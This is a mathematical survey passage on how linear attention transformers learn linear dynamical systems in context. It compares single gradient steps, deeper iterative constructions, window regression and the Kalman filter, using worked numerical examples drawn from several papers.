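Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, found the weights that minimise the loss in a simple noiseless case. Their $W$ multiplies each coordinate $j$ by its own complex number $w_j$ of modulus 1, which describes rotations in separate planes. Every sequence starts from a vector of ones. The layer receives tokens that already combine $x_t$ with $x_{t-1}$, and each block of its weight matrices must be a multiple of the identity.

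Under these restrictions, the best weights take one gradient step from zero. For the summed risk, and with $N$ as the length of the longest training sequence, the step size is

$$\frac{\sum_{T=2}^{N}T}{\sum_{T=2}^{N}\big(T^2+(d-1)T\big)}\approx\frac{3}{2N}.$$

The step size is fixed but the summed risk grows, so at position $t$ of a long sequence of length $N$, the layer predicts about $1.5\,t/N$ times the correct value. The prediction is half the correct size a third of the way through, correct at two thirds, and 50% too large at the end. The squared error, averaged over all positions, is a quarter of the observations' squared norm. Dividing the sum by the number of examples removes this particular error.

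Sander and colleagues also studied layers that receive plain observations and learn a positional encoding. With at least $d$ heads, such a layer can predict perfectly without implementing gradient descent. It multiplies the complex conjugate of each coordinate of $x_{t-1}$ by the same coordinate of $x_t$, which gives $w_j$. This works because every coordinate starts at 1 and keeps modulus 1. If a coordinate started at 2, the product would be $4w_j$.

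In an experiment with general orthogonal matrices in five dimensions, they compared stacks of up to six linear attention layers with the same number of gradient steps. One or two layers were competitive, but from three layers on, gradient descent had a far lower error. Their theorem covers only one layer, so it doesn't predict the result for deeper stacks. The bias that Ding and colleagues identified in masked stacks may partly explain the deeper stacks' higher error. A full transformer with softmax and feed-forward blocks did better than gradient descent.

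### The starting point sets the covariance

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* keeps the same type of $W$ but draws the starting vector $x_1$ at random. It analyses what a single linear attention layer learns under gradient flow when its initial weights already have the block pattern of a gradient step. The layer divides its sums by the number of examples.

Training converges to one plain gradient step from zero if the distribution of $x_1$ is sufficiently symmetric. The condition is that a product of powers of different coordinates averages to zero whenever one coordinate appears in it to the first power. Independent coordinates with mean zero and finite moments satisfy this. For long training sequences, the step size tends to

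$$\eta=\frac{\mathbb E[x_{1,j}^4]}{\mathbb E[x_{1,j}^6]} .$$

Since $W$ preserves the modulus of every coordinate, coordinate $j$ of each observation has squared modulus $x_{1,j}^2$. The diagonal entries of $\hat\Sigma$ equal these squares at every sequence length. The off-diagonal entries approach zero as the sequence grows, as long as no two coordinates rotate at the same speed. In a long sequence, the layer therefore multiplies the correct value of coordinate $j$ by $\eta\,x_{1,j}^2$, and lengthening the sequence further does not bring this factor closer to 1.

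For a standard Gaussian start, the fourth and sixth moments are 3 and 15, so the step size is 3/15, or 1/5. If a sequence starts at (1, 3), the layer predicts 0.2 times the correct value for the first coordinate and 1.8 times the correct value for the second. The prediction is correct only for a coordinate that starts at $\pm\sqrt5$, about ±2.24.

The paper proves that the ratio of predicted to correct values averages 1/5. This average overstates the failure, because small coordinates have the lowest ratios and contribute little to the error. When coordinates are weighted by squared size, the average ratio is 3/5. The squared error is 40% of the observations' variance.

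The paper shows that, once the symmetry condition holds, prediction is correct if and only if $\eta\hat\Sigma x_t$ tends to $x_t$ in long sequences for every start and every $W$. Gaussian, gamma and Poisson starts all fail this condition. The paper gives an example that satisfies it, in which one coordinate starts at $c$ or $-c$ and the rest start at zero. A step size of $1/c^2$ then cancels the only nonzero entry of $\hat\Sigma$. The important property is the constant magnitude. If every coordinate starts at 1 or −1 with independent random signs, a step size of 1 also gives correct predictions in the limit for almost every $W$.

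The vector of ones that Sander and colleagues used also has constant magnitudes, but it violates the symmetry condition. If training can change only the diagonal entries of the two relevant weight blocks, the layer still converges to a plain gradient step, whose size tends to 1. The paper proves that without this restriction, training does not end at plain gradient descent, even though a plain gradient step would predict well from this start. In simulations, the two blocks became dense matrices with strong diagonals, which resembles preconditioned gradient descent. Training does converge to the plain gradient step from a Gaussian start, but there the step predicts badly.

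The simulations used five-dimensional sequences of 100 observations. For Gaussian starts, the step size and the average ratio converged to their theoretical values, and for the sparse start, the predictions became correct. Random Gaussian initial weights gave different final weights but the same test results, so the failure does not depend on the special initialisation.

Noiseless linear rules are a simplification, and the evidence that they resemble text is thin. Sander and colleagues divided *Moby-Dick* into windows of five tokens, represented each token by a 1,280-dimensional GPT-2 embedding and fitted a matrix $W$ to each window. After they shuffled the tokens, four times as many windows had a measurable error. But five vectors in 1,280 dimensions almost always allow an exact fit, unless a token recurs with a different successor. The test therefore mostly measures how often tokens repeat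 within a window, not whether text follows linear dynamics.

### Noise makes the variance depend on the rule

If fresh noise enters at every step and $W$ shrinks old values, the sequence gradually forgets where it started. Its covariance then depends on $W$. In one dimension, the rule is

$$x_{t+1}=w\,x_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad 0<w<1 .$$

After many steps, the variance $v$ of the observations no longer changes, so it must satisfy $v=w^2v+\sigma^2$. This gives

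$$v=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-w^2}.$$

Over a long sequence, the average of $x_{i+1}x_i$ tends to $wv$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ from zero therefore predicts $\eta\,wv\,x_t$, while the best prediction is $w\,x_t$. The correct step size is $1/v$, which equals $(1-w^2)/\sigma^2$.

With $\sigma=1$, the correct step size is 0.96 for $w=0.2$ and 0.36 for $w=0.8$. The compromise of 0.66, halfway between them, gives estimates of about 0.14 and 1.47 for these two coefficients. The second estimate is far too large, and because it is above 1, it describes a series that grows, while the true series keeps returning towards zero.

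The two mistakes also add very different amounts of error. For $w=0.2$, the wrong coefficient adds only 0.004 to the squared prediction error, on top of the unavoidable noise variance of 1. For $w=0.8$, it adds 1.23, not much less than the 1.78 that predicting zero would add. A smaller step of about 0.43 keeps the added error below 0.07 for every $w$ between 0.2 and 0.8, but no step size can reduce it to zero for more than one value of $w$.

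### A straight line and a cubic

A linear attention layer is not limited to the gradient step. If its tokens hold both $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$, it can also use the average of $x_i^2$. Cole and colleagues analysed a layer that multiplies the last observation by a weighted sum of the two averages. In a long sequence, its estimate of the coefficient tends to

$$\hat w=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-w^2}\,(a\,w+b),$$

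where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the trained weights. The term with $a$ is the gradient step. To be correct for every task, the layer would need

$$a\,w+b=\frac{w(1-w^2)}{\sigma^2}$$

throughout the range of $w$. The left-hand side is a straight line in $w$ and the right-hand side is a cubic, so they cannot agree on an interval.

The layer's estimate can equal the true $w$ at two values. With $\sigma=1$ and $a=b=0.16$, it is exact at $w=0.2$ and $w=0.8$, which the plain gradient step cannot achieve. But at $w=0.5$ the layer returns 0.32. Cole and colleagues use this mismatch in their proof, which takes the smallest, middle and largest values of $w$ and shows that no line passes through all three points required for exact estimates.

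Their Theorem 2 turns this into a lower bound. Let $w$ range over an interval between 0 and 1, and measure the layer by its expected squared distance from $w\,x_T$ for the worst $w$ in that interval. As the sequence length $T$ grows, the lowest achievable value of this error stays above a positive constant. The theorem applies only under several restrictions:

- the sequences are one-dimensional;
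- the layer has no softmax and no feed-forward block, and some of its weights are fixed at zero so that the prediction is a multiple of $x_T$ alone;
- the remaining weights are bounded, although the bound can be as large as one likes and doesn't affect the constant.

Cole and colleagues expect similar results in higher dimensions and for unrestricted single layers, but did not prove them. They expect this because the error is a polynomial in the weights, while its dependence on $w$ includes the non-polynomial factor $1/(1-w^2)$.

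The theorem doesn't give the size of the constant, but it can be calculated from the limiting formula. For $w$ between 0.2 and 0.8, the smallest worst-case error is about 1.8% of the noise variance. It rises to about 19% if the interval extends to 0.95. The failure is therefore serious only when the influence of past values fades slowly in some of the series.

The weights that achieve the 1.8% barely use the gradient step. With $\sigma=1$, $a$ is close to zero and $b$ is close to 0.32, so the layer estimates $w$ almost entirely from the spread of the observations. It returns 0.33 for $w=0.2$ and 0.88 for $w=0.8$. This works only because every sequence has the same noise variance, so a wide spread indicates a large coefficient.

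Training minimises the average error over tasks rather than the worst-case error. The average error still cannot be zero if the training tasks cover an interval of $w$, because the line and the cubic cannot match across a whole interval. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) proves a related result, that linear self-attention has a strictly higher expected error than the optimal linear predictor on autoregressive processes.

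### How depth corrects the step size

Least squares avoids the problem because it divides by the variance observed in the sequence itself. In the construction of von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, several layers approximate this division by a version of the Richardson iteration, an old method for solving linear equations. In its basic form, it repeats

$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\,(x_T-\hat\Sigma z),\qquad z=0\ \text{at the start}.$$

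After $\ell$ repetitions,

$$z=\big(I-(I-\alpha\hat\Sigma)^{\ell}\big)\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}x_T .$$

The remaining error shrinks as long as every eigenvalue of $\alpha\hat\Sigma$ lies between 0 and 2. One value of $\alpha$ can meet this requirement for many covariances, whereas a single gradient step needs exactly the right step size for each covariance.

In the one-dimensional example with $\sigma=1$, the estimated coefficient after $\ell$ repetitions is $w\,(1-(1-\alpha v)^{\ell})$. With $\alpha=0.5$, long sequences give these estimates:

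| Repetitions | $w=0.2$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.333 | 1.111 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.444 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 0.178 | 0.481 | 0.847 |
| 4 | 0.189 | 0.494 | 0.782 |
| 6 | 0.198 | 0.499 | 0.797 |

One repetition is an ordinary gradient step of size 0.5, and it produces errors in both directions. For $w=0.8$, each repetition overshoots the correct value, so the estimates alternate above and below it, but the overshoot shrinks by more than half each time.

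Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues did not bound the error of their construction, but Cole and colleagues gave a bound for noisy systems. In Cole and colleagues' construction, each token contains $x_t$, $x_{t-1}$ and two blocks of zeros used as working space for $z$. In every layer, a linear map after the attention adds $\alpha x_t$. A last layer multiplies $z$ by the average of $x_{i+1}x_i^{\top}$, as in the earlier construction.

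Their Theorem 1 states that a linear transformer with a depth of order $\log T$ can reach an error of order

$$\frac{\log T}{T}$$

on long sequences. This holds in any dimension and for the worst $W$ whose eigenvalues lie between two fixed limits inside the interval from 0 to 1. Apart from the logarithm, the error falls at the rate that one expects from estimating a fixed number of parameters.

The depth grows with $T$ because the error left by the iteration must be as small as the error of least squares. Least squares estimates $W$ from finite data, and its squared error falls roughly as $1/T$. The iteration's error shrinks by a constant factor with each layer, so the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of $T$. In the example above, each repetition multiplies the remaining fraction of the coefficient by at most 0.48. Bringing the square of that fraction down to $1/T$ takes about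 three repetitions for 100 observations and about six for 10,000. The general proof uses looser bounds on the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$, so the depth it guarantees is considerably larger.

In rare sequences, $\hat\Sigma$ is nearly singular or unusually large, and the iteration may converge slowly or diverge. Cole and colleagues show that such sequences are too improbable to affect the rate. They prove only that suitable weights exist and leave open whether training finds them.

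### Is dependence the cause?

Dependence in the data is neither necessary nor sufficient for the failure that Cole and colleagues' lower bound establishes for single-layer linear transformers. Their description of the bound as revealing an "inability to learn from dependent data" is therefore too broad.

Suppose the pairs in a prompt are independent, with labels $y_i=w\,x_i+\varepsilon_i$ and inputs of variance $\sigma^2/(1-w^2)$. The averages have the same limits as before, so a gradient step of size 0.66 again gives an estimate of 0.14 when $w=0.2$ and 1.47 when $w=0.8$.

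Conversely, if the observations still form a sequence but the noise has variance $1-w^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$, every sequence has variance 1, whatever its coefficient $w$. A single gradient step of size 1 then estimates every $w$ correctly in the limit, even though neighbouring observations are as strongly correlated as before. In one dimension, dividing each original series by its own standard deviation would have the same effect.

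Dependence still makes the averages converge more slowly in this second case. For $w=0.8$, the average of $x_{i+1}x_i$ over a long sequence is about as precise as an average over one fifth as many independent pairs with the same correlation. More observations make up for this loss of precision, as they do for correlated inputs in a fixed regression task, but they do not correct the error from a step of the wrong size.

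The lower bound therefore arises mainly because the rule determines the distribution of the inputs. In several dimensions, with the symmetric matrices $W$ that Cole and colleagues consider, the covariance of a long sequence is $\sigma^2(I-W^2)^{-1}$. The ideal preconditioner for a single step is then $(I-W^2)/\sigma^2$, which depends on the same rule that the step is meant to estimate.

One gradient step mispredicts noiseless sequences for a similar reason, except that the starting point sets the covariance. The factor $\lambda\,\mathbb E[\lambda^2]/\mathbb E[\lambda^3]$ that Zhang and colleagues found for independent examples with varying variances becomes $\lambda/5$ if the variance $\lambda$ is the square of a standard Gaussian variable. A noiseless sequence with a Gaussian start has the same factor, with $\lambda=x_{1,j}^2$.

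*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* concludes from its Gaussian result that learning from sequences differs from learning from regression examples, but it compares sequences with regression prompts that all share one covariance. The difference disappears when the covariance of the independent examples varies from prompt to prompt as it does for the sequences.

### Varying covariance and the need for depth

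Independent data also require depth when their covariance varies. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, studied noiseless regression prompts whose input covariance can have eigenvalues anywhere between 1 and $\kappa$. If each layer leaves the inputs unchanged and only updates the labels, as in plain or preconditioned gradient descent, the network needs on the order of $\sqrt\kappa$ layers. If the layers can also transform the inputs, it needs on the order of $\log\kappa$. With fewer layers, the relative error is at least one half on some prompt.

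The lower bounds come from a scaling argument. Multiplying all the examples' inputs and labels by a number $\gamma$ does not change the rule, so the prediction for a given query should not change either. But the output of $L$ layers that leave the inputs unchanged is a polynomial of degree $L$ in $\gamma^2$ that equals zero at $\gamma=0$. A polynomial of low degree cannot rise from zero and then stay nearly constant over a wide range. When layers also transform the inputs, the degree can grow exponentially with depth, which is why far fewer layers are enough.

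Both bounds are tight up to constant factors. The Chebyshev iteration, which uses a different step size in each layer, reaches the $\sqrt\kappa$ rate, and the Newton iteration that Fu and colleagues built from attention layers reaches the $\log\kappa$ rate.

The required depth depends on the range of covariances and on how the eigenvalues are distributed. In the randomly rotated setting of Bordelon and colleagues, eigenvalues that decay as a power law leave some directions with very little variance, so the error falls only as a power of the depth, even with unlimited examples and width. In the example with $w$ between 0.2 and 0.8, the variance changes by a factor of only about 2.7, so the error falls exponentially with depth.

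A deep network can also overfit the training covariances. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that, for certain training distributions, a network of $L$ layers can have zero training error and still make large errors on a test distribution that differs from the training distribution by an amount exponentially small in $L$. The one-layer example that was exact for $w=0.2$ and $w=0.8$ but not for $w=0.5$ is a simple case of the same problem. Networks that repeat one layer with the same weights avoid this problem if large eigenvalues occur often enough in the training data, which is a mild condition. The Richardson iteration also repeats one layer.

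### Is a constant depth enough?

A constant depth is enough for long sequences if some fixed error is acceptable and the range of $W$ is limited. Six repetitions bring all three estimates in the table to within 0.003 of the true coefficients. Cole and colleagues do not determine whether a network of constant depth can make the error vanish as the sequence grows, nor do they show that a depth of order $\log T$ is necessary.

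The one-layer argument suggests that constant depth is not enough for linear attention with bounded weights. In a long one-dimensional sequence, the averages available to the network depend only on $v=\sigma^2/(1-w^2)$ and $wv$. Any fixed number of layers therefore multiplies $x_T$ by a polynomial in these two quantities, and may add a similar multiple of $x_{T-1}$. Perfect prediction would require the polynomial to equal $w$ on a whole interval. Both are ratios of polynomials in $w$, so they would then agree for every $w$, including values far above 1. But $v$ and $wv$ both tend to zero as $w$ grows without limit, so the polynomial tends to a constant and cannot keep equalling $w$. Some error therefore remains at every fixed depth, although it shrinks quickly as layers are added.

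A depth of order $\log T$ may still be more than necessary. In the one-dimensional example, Newton's method, which squares the remaining error at each step, would need three iterations for a sequence of 10,000 observations, compared with seven for the Richardson iteration. Its iteration count grows only as $\log \log T$. However, Fu and colleagues built their Newton iteration for regression prompts, and a masked network would have to run it separately at every position.

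The polynomial argument doesn't apply to networks that can divide, such as those with softmax, normalisation or nonlinear feed-forward blocks. A single mesa-layer, which solves least squares directly, is enough once each token contains both an observation and the one before it.

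## Latent state: regression on past observations compared with filtering

Least squares corrects the size of the gradient step when each observation reveals the whole state of a system. If the observations reveal only part of the state, or are noisy, earlier observations can help predict the next one in ways the last observation alone cannot. Even the best rule for predicting each observation from the previous one then leaves an avoidable error, which neither a longer sequence nor a deeper network removes.

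### Why one observation is not enough

Suppose a quantity $h_t$ changes slowly and an inaccurate instrument measures it:

$$h_{t+1}=0.9\,h_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad x_t=h_t+\delta_t .$$

The disturbance $\varepsilon_t$ has variance 0.19 and the measurement noise $\delta_t$ has variance 1. Both are Gaussian and independent over time. The latent state $h_t$ then has variance $0.19/(1-0.81)=1$, so each observation $x_t$ has variance 2, half of it from measurement noise. Observations $k$ steps apart have covariance $0.9^k$.

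Without context, the best prediction of the next observation is zero, with a mean squared error of 2. The best multiple of the last observation is $0.45\,x_t$, which lowers the error to 1.595. The coefficient is half the state's coefficient of 0.9 because half of the variance in $x_t$ is measurement noise, which doesn't help predict the next observation. The least-squares estimate from neighbouring pairs converges to 0.45 as the sequence grows, so its error approaches 1.595.

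Adding the second-last observation reduces the error further, to 1.492. The best combination is $0.336\,x_t+0.254\,x_{t-1}$. Because the instrument is noisy, $x_{t-1}$ is useful as a second measurement of nearly the same state. If the instrument were exact, $x_{t-1}$ would add nothing once $x_t$ was known.

### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, uses the whole past without storing it. It keeps only an estimate $\hat h_t$ of the current state and the covariance $P_t$ of the error in that estimate. For observations that are single numbers, $x_t=c^{\top}h_t+\delta_t$, each new observation triggers three calculations. The filter first moves its estimate forward by the known rule, which makes the estimate less certain:

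$$\hat h_{t+1|t}=A\hat h_t,\qquad P_{t+1|t}=AP_tA^{\top}+\Sigma_\varepsilon .$$

It then computes a gain, which weighs the uncertainty about the state against the variance $\sigma_\delta^2$ of the measurement noise:

$$k_{t+1}=\frac{P_{t+1|t}\,c}{c^{\top}P_{t+1|t}\,c+\sigma_\delta^2}.$$

Finally, it corrects the estimate in proportion to the error of its forecast:

$$\hat h_{t+1}=\hat h_{t+1|t}+k_{t+1}\big(x_{t+1}-c^{\top}\hat h_{t+1|t}\big),\qquad P_{t+1}=(I-k_{t+1}c^{\top})P_{t+1|t}.$$

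Suppose the first two readings in the example are 2 and 0. Before any reading, the state estimate is 0 with variance 1, so the gain is 0.5 and the first reading moves the estimate to 1. The forecast for the second reading is 0.9, with a state variance of 0.595. The gain is now 0.373, and the reading of 0 lowers the estimate to 0.564. The forecast for the third reading is therefore 0.51, whereas a predictor that uses only the last observation would forecast 0.

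The variances and gains don't depend on the readings, as Kozdoba, Marecek and colleagues (2018), in *On-Line Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems*, point out, and they converge to fixed values if the observations eventually reveal the whole state. In the example, the variance $P$ of the predicted state must satisfy

$$P=0.81\,\frac{P}{P+1}+0.19,$$

which simplifies to $P^2=0.19$, so $P$ is 0.436. The next reading adds measurement noise of variance 1, which gives an error of 1.436. With Gaussian noise, no other use of past observations does better.

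The filter requires $A$, $c$ and both noise variances. A transformer that receives a new system with every prompt has none of these values, so the filter's error is a lower limit that the transformer can approach only after learning about the system from the prompt. For this reason, von Oswald and colleagues describe the transformer's task as harder than classical Kalman filtering.

### From the filter to a regression

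Once the gain has settled at 0.304, the forecast $\hat x_{t+1}$ in the example follows a simple rule:

$$\hat x_{t+1}=0.627\,\hat x_t+0.273\,x_t .$$

The two numbers are $0.9\times(1-0.304)$ and $0.9\times0.304$. Substituting the rule into itself $s$ times gives

$$\hat x_{t+1}=0.273\,x_t+0.171\,x_{t-1}+0.107\,x_{t-2}+\dots+0.627^{s}\,\hat x_{t+1-s}.$$

The weight on an observation thus shrinks by a factor of 0.627 for every step back in time. The last term contains everything older than the window of $s$ observations, and it is small if $s$ is large. Window regression drops this term and uses least squares to fit the forecast as a linear function of the last $s$ observations, which does not require knowing the system.

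With the best weights for each window, the error in the example approaches the filter's quickly:

| Observations in the window | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 1.595 |
| 2 | 1.492 |
| 3 | 1.457 |
| 4 | 1.444 |
| 5 | 1.439 |
| All (Kalman filter) | 1.436 |

From the second observation on, each further observation cuts the remaining gap to a little under 40% of its previous size, close to the square of 0.627. Sattar, Choi and colleagues prove the general version for multidimensional systems in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026). They bound the squared difference between the filter's state estimate and its truncated form by a quantity proportional to $\rho^{2s}$, where $\rho$ is any number below 1 that exceeds the largest eigenvalue modulus of the matrix that replaces 0.627.

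Kozdoba and colleagues prove that the influence of old observations fades exponentially in any observable system whose disturbances affect every direction of the state. This holds even if the state grows, rather than shrinking by a factor of 0.9 per step as in the example, because new disturbances make old observations obsolete. If $h_{t+1}=h_t+\varepsilon_t$ and the measurement noise has variance 1, a disturbance variance of 1 gives a decay factor of 0.38 per step. The factor rises to 0.90 for a disturbance variance of 0.01 and to 0.99 for 0.0001.

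Without disturbances to the state, the filter's weights on past readings may not decay. Kozdoba and colleagues give the example of a constant state measured with noise, for which the filter in effect averages all the readings, giving old and new ones equal weight. Averaging a window of the last $s$ readings still estimates the constant, but the excess error is $1/s$ of the noise variance, so halving the excess requires doubling the window.

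### Fitting the window from dependent data

The examples in a window regression overlap, and their errors are correlated. The filter's forecast errors are independent, but a short window adds the omitted last term to them. With a window of one observation, the correlation is −0.11 between successive errors and 0.15 between errors two steps apart. The omitted term is also correlated with the observations inside the window, so those observations partly substitute for the older ones and get larger weights. With a window of two, the best weights are 0.336 and 0.254, compared with 0.273 and 0.171 in the filter.

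Least squares can still find the best weights for its window, because this only requires the averages over the sequence to converge, which they do in a stable system such as this one.

A longer window reduces truncation error but adds coefficients to estimate. Fitting $s$ coefficients to $n$ observations adds roughly $s/n$ times the noise variance to the error. In the example, this makes a window of three best for 50 observations and a window of six best for 1,000. The best length grows slowly because truncation error falls exponentially as the window lengthens. The guarantee of Sattar and colleagues likewise requires a window that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

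Gradient descent can also do the fitting. Kozdoba and colleagues update the window's weights by one gradient step after each observation, with a step size of $1/\sqrt t$ at time $t$, and keep the weight vector within a ball of radius $D$. They compare the total squared error with that of the best Kalman filter in a finite family, chosen after the whole sequence is known. For a long enough window, the excess after $T$ observations is at most

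$$C+2(D^2+B^2)\sqrt T+\epsilon T ,$$

where $B$ bounds the size of the observations, $C$ depends on the family, and $\epsilon$ is as small as one likes but determines the window. The bound holds for any bounded sequence, including one that no linear system generated, so it requires no independence and no probability model. It is loose for short sequences. With $D=1$ and $B=3$, the middle term alone averages 0.1 per observation after 40,000 observations.

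The simulations used a two-dimensional state with coefficients of 0.999 and 0.5, and the sum of the two coordinates was observed with noise. Truncating the filter to two observations gave considerably better forecasts than repeating the last value. As the window grew, the truncated filter's error approached the full filter's, but more slowly when the disturbances were small.

Window regression can produce the filter's state estimate as a by-product. Sattar and colleagues study a two-layer linear network that predicts several future observations from a window of past observations and control inputs. Its hidden layer is narrow, so it must compress the window into a few numbers that suffice to predict the future, and the state estimate is such a summary. They prove that, at the minimum of the training loss, the hidden layer approximates the filter's estimate, up to an invertible linear change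 of coordinates that no data could determine. The squared difference between the two falls roughly in proportion to $1/T$ for a training sequence of length $T$.

This is ordinary training on one long sequence from one system, not in-context learning. But it affects how to interpret in-context results, because a regression that never receives the state or the system's parameters can learn to make nearly the same predictions as a filter. Accurate predictions alone therefore don't show which of the two a transformer computes.

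### Transformers trained on partly observed systems

Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) also trained transformers on sequences from partially observed systems. The state had 15 dimensions, each observation had five, and each sequence contained 50 observations. Each sequence had its own random orthogonal transition matrix $W$ and random matrix $C$, which mapped the state to the observations.

Their theory for this case stacks the last $k$ observations into one vector $z_t$. Without noise,

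$$z_t=O_k\,h_{t-k+1},\qquad z_{t+1}=O_kW\,h_{t-k+1},\qquad O_k=\begin{pmatrix}C\\CW\\\vdots\\CW^{k-1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $z_t$ has at least as many entries as the state and $O_k$ has full rank, $z_t$ determines the state, and a fixed matrix maps $z_t$ to $z_{t+1}$. The stacked vectors then form a fully observed linear system, so the earlier gradient and least-squares constructions apply directly. With a 15-dimensional state and five-dimensional observations, $k$ must be at least 3. After 18 observations, least squares on windows of three has enough examples to predict the nineteenth exactly.

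Von Oswald and colleagues show that when the noise is Gaussian, the most likely next observation given the last $k$ is still a linear function of them. Regression therefore remains the right form of prediction, but no fixed $k$ captures all the useful information in the past observations, and a longer window helps, as in the table.

The trained transformers again had to assemble the windows themselves. In a seven-layer softmax transformer, a linear decoder could recover observations 46 to 49 with low error from the first layer's output at position 50. Together with the current observation, these make a window of five, which contains 25 numbers that need space in the token. Von Oswald and colleagues varied the token size from five to 80 dimensions, and the older observations were easier to decode in networks with larger tokens.

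They also repeated their test for a preconditioned input, using stacked vectors of five observations, and the decoder's accuracy again improved with depth. The transformer's prediction error over the sequence closely followed that of seven steps of their least-squares construction on stacked observations. The two-layer model with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer was again a strong baseline.

These results extend the regression account to systems with a latent state, because the copying range grew when the task required it. A filter's forecast also depends on several past observations, so using them doesn't distinguish window regression from filtering. The decoders for the preconditioned input provide more specific evidence for regression, with the same limits as in the fully observed experiments.

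### The best single layer for a window of one

Von Oswald and colleagues did not determine which weights are optimal for data with a latent state. Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026) do so for a single linear attention layer in *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*. Each token contains a window of $s$ observations and the next observation. In the last token, the slot for the next observation is empty, and the layer fills it with its prediction of $x_T$. Another linear attention layer, with $s+1$ heads and position encodings, could build these tokens from the raw sequence.

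Every sequence comes from a new system with a random transition matrix $A$ and a random observation vector $c$. The theorem requires the following:

- the observations are single numbers, and both the disturbances and the measurement noise are Gaussian and affect every direction;
- no eigenvalue of $A$ has a modulus above 1, and the eigenvalues are distinct;
- $A$ and $-A$ are equally likely;
- training penalises only the error on the last observation.

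For windows of one observation, Vladarean and colleagues prove that the best layer takes one gradient step from zero on the squared error of predicting each observation from the one before. With $Q=\sum_{i=1}^{T-2}x_ix_{i+1}$, it predicts

$$\hat x_T=\frac{\eta}{T-2}\,Q\,x_{T-1},\qquad \eta=\frac{(T-2)\,\mathbb E[x_{T-1}x_T\,Q]}{\mathbb E[x_{T-1}^2\,Q^2]} .$$

Every observation depends on the whole past. To handle this, the proof unrolls the system back to its initial state and uses a formula for Gaussian variables that reduces averages of products of four or six observations to averages of products of two.

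The condition on $A$ and $-A$ explains why the layer doesn't use the other averages available to it. Replacing $A$ by $-A$ changes the distribution of the sequence in the same way as reversing the sign of every second observation. This reverses the relation between neighbouring observations but leaves the average of $x_i^2$ unchanged, so that average gives no information about the sign of the coefficient. Cole and colleagues, by contrast, used only positive coefficients, so the spread of the observations was informative in their setting.

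Vladarean and colleagues tested the theorem on sequences of 30 observations from systems with a five-dimensional state. They sampled thousands of new systems for each of 8,000 training iterations. In four settings with different distributions of systems, each trained matrix had the predicted form, with a single nonzero entry. In the simplest setting, where $A$ was diagonal, the nonzero entries were −1.36 and −1.34, which multiply to a step size of about 1.8.

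### Optimal among single layers, but not accurate

The theorem gives the best weights for one layer but not the remaining error. Suppose the coefficient in the running example is 0.9 or −0.9 with equal probability. In a long sequence, the best step size is then 0.5. The layer predicts $\pm0.45\,x_t$ with the correct sign, and its error is 1.595. No other prediction from one observation has a lower error, but the filter's error is lower, at 1.436.

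The layer can reach 1.595 only because all the observations have the same variance of 2. Now suppose that half of the sequences have a coefficient of ±0.99, with the noise unchanged. Their observations have a variance of about 10.5, and the best step size over all sequences drops to 0.096. In long sequences, the errors are:

| Coefficient of the state | Best single layer | Best use of one observation | Kalman filter |
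|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.9 | 1.860 | 1.595 | 1.436 |
| ±0.99 | 2.078 | 2.077 | 1.529 |

The step size suits the sequences with large observations but is far too small for the others. More layers can close the gap between the first two columns, but closing the gap between the last two requires a longer window.

The theorem is therefore compatible with Cole and colleagues' lower bound for single layers, because the theorem concerns which weights minimise the average error, while the lower bound shows that in their setting even the best weights leave an error that doesn't vanish. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* considers a third case, in which the weights are tuned to a single autoregressive process and each token contains a long enough window for that process. For Gaussian data, the excess error of the best single layer then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the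 sequence length $n$ grows, because fixed weights can store the right correction for one process.

### Longer windows

With longer windows, a plain gradient step is no longer a good substitute for least squares, because the observations in a window are correlated. In the running example, with the best step size for the known system, the error of a single step is 1.494 for two observations and 1.458 for four, but rises to 1.517 for ten, even though least squares on ten observations nearly matches the filter. Similar observations push the forecast in the same direction, so the step has to be small to compensate. A fixed preconditioner could correct this for one system, but the correlations change from system to system.

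When $s$ is 2 or more, Vladarean and colleagues prove a lemma about which entries of the weight matrices can be zero, but they have no theorem for the best layer. Flipping the sign of $A$ flips the sign of every second observation. The prediction of $x_T$ can therefore combine $x_{T-1}$ with averages of products of observations an odd number of steps apart, such as $x_ix_{i+1}$, and $x_{T-2}$ with averages of products of those an even number of steps apart, such as $x_i^2$ or $x_ix_{i+2}$. This gives a checkerboard of zeros in the matrix that combines keys and queries. The lemma shows that such weights are consistent with the problem's symmetry, not that the best weights must have this form.

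Training produced the checkerboard for windows of two to four observations in most settings. The exception was a window of three in systems with non-symmetric transition matrices, where some entries that should have been zero were about −0.03, compared with −0.07 to −0.12 for the others.

These layers compute more than a gradient step. Let $S$ be the average of $zz^{\top}$ over the windows $z$ in the prompt, which is the curvature of the window risk. Let $g$ be the average of each window times the observation that follows, which is the downhill direction at zero weights. Least squares would use the weights $S^{-1}g$. For an even $s$, the layer uses

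$$\xi_1Pg+PSq+\xi_2\,p ,$$

where the matrix $P$, the vectors $p$ and $q$ and the number $\xi_1$ are fixed after training, and $\xi_2$ depends on the prompt. Vladarean and colleagues compare this with the preconditioned conjugate gradient method, which solves linear equations by steps whose directions take account of the curvature and of earlier steps. Two steps of that method from zero give

$$\tau_2Pg+\tau_1PSPg ,$$

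with $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ computed from the data. The first terms match up to scaling. The second terms would match if $q$ pointed in the same direction as $Pg$. But $Pg$ changes with every prompt and $q$ does not, so a single layer can't carry out the second step exactly.

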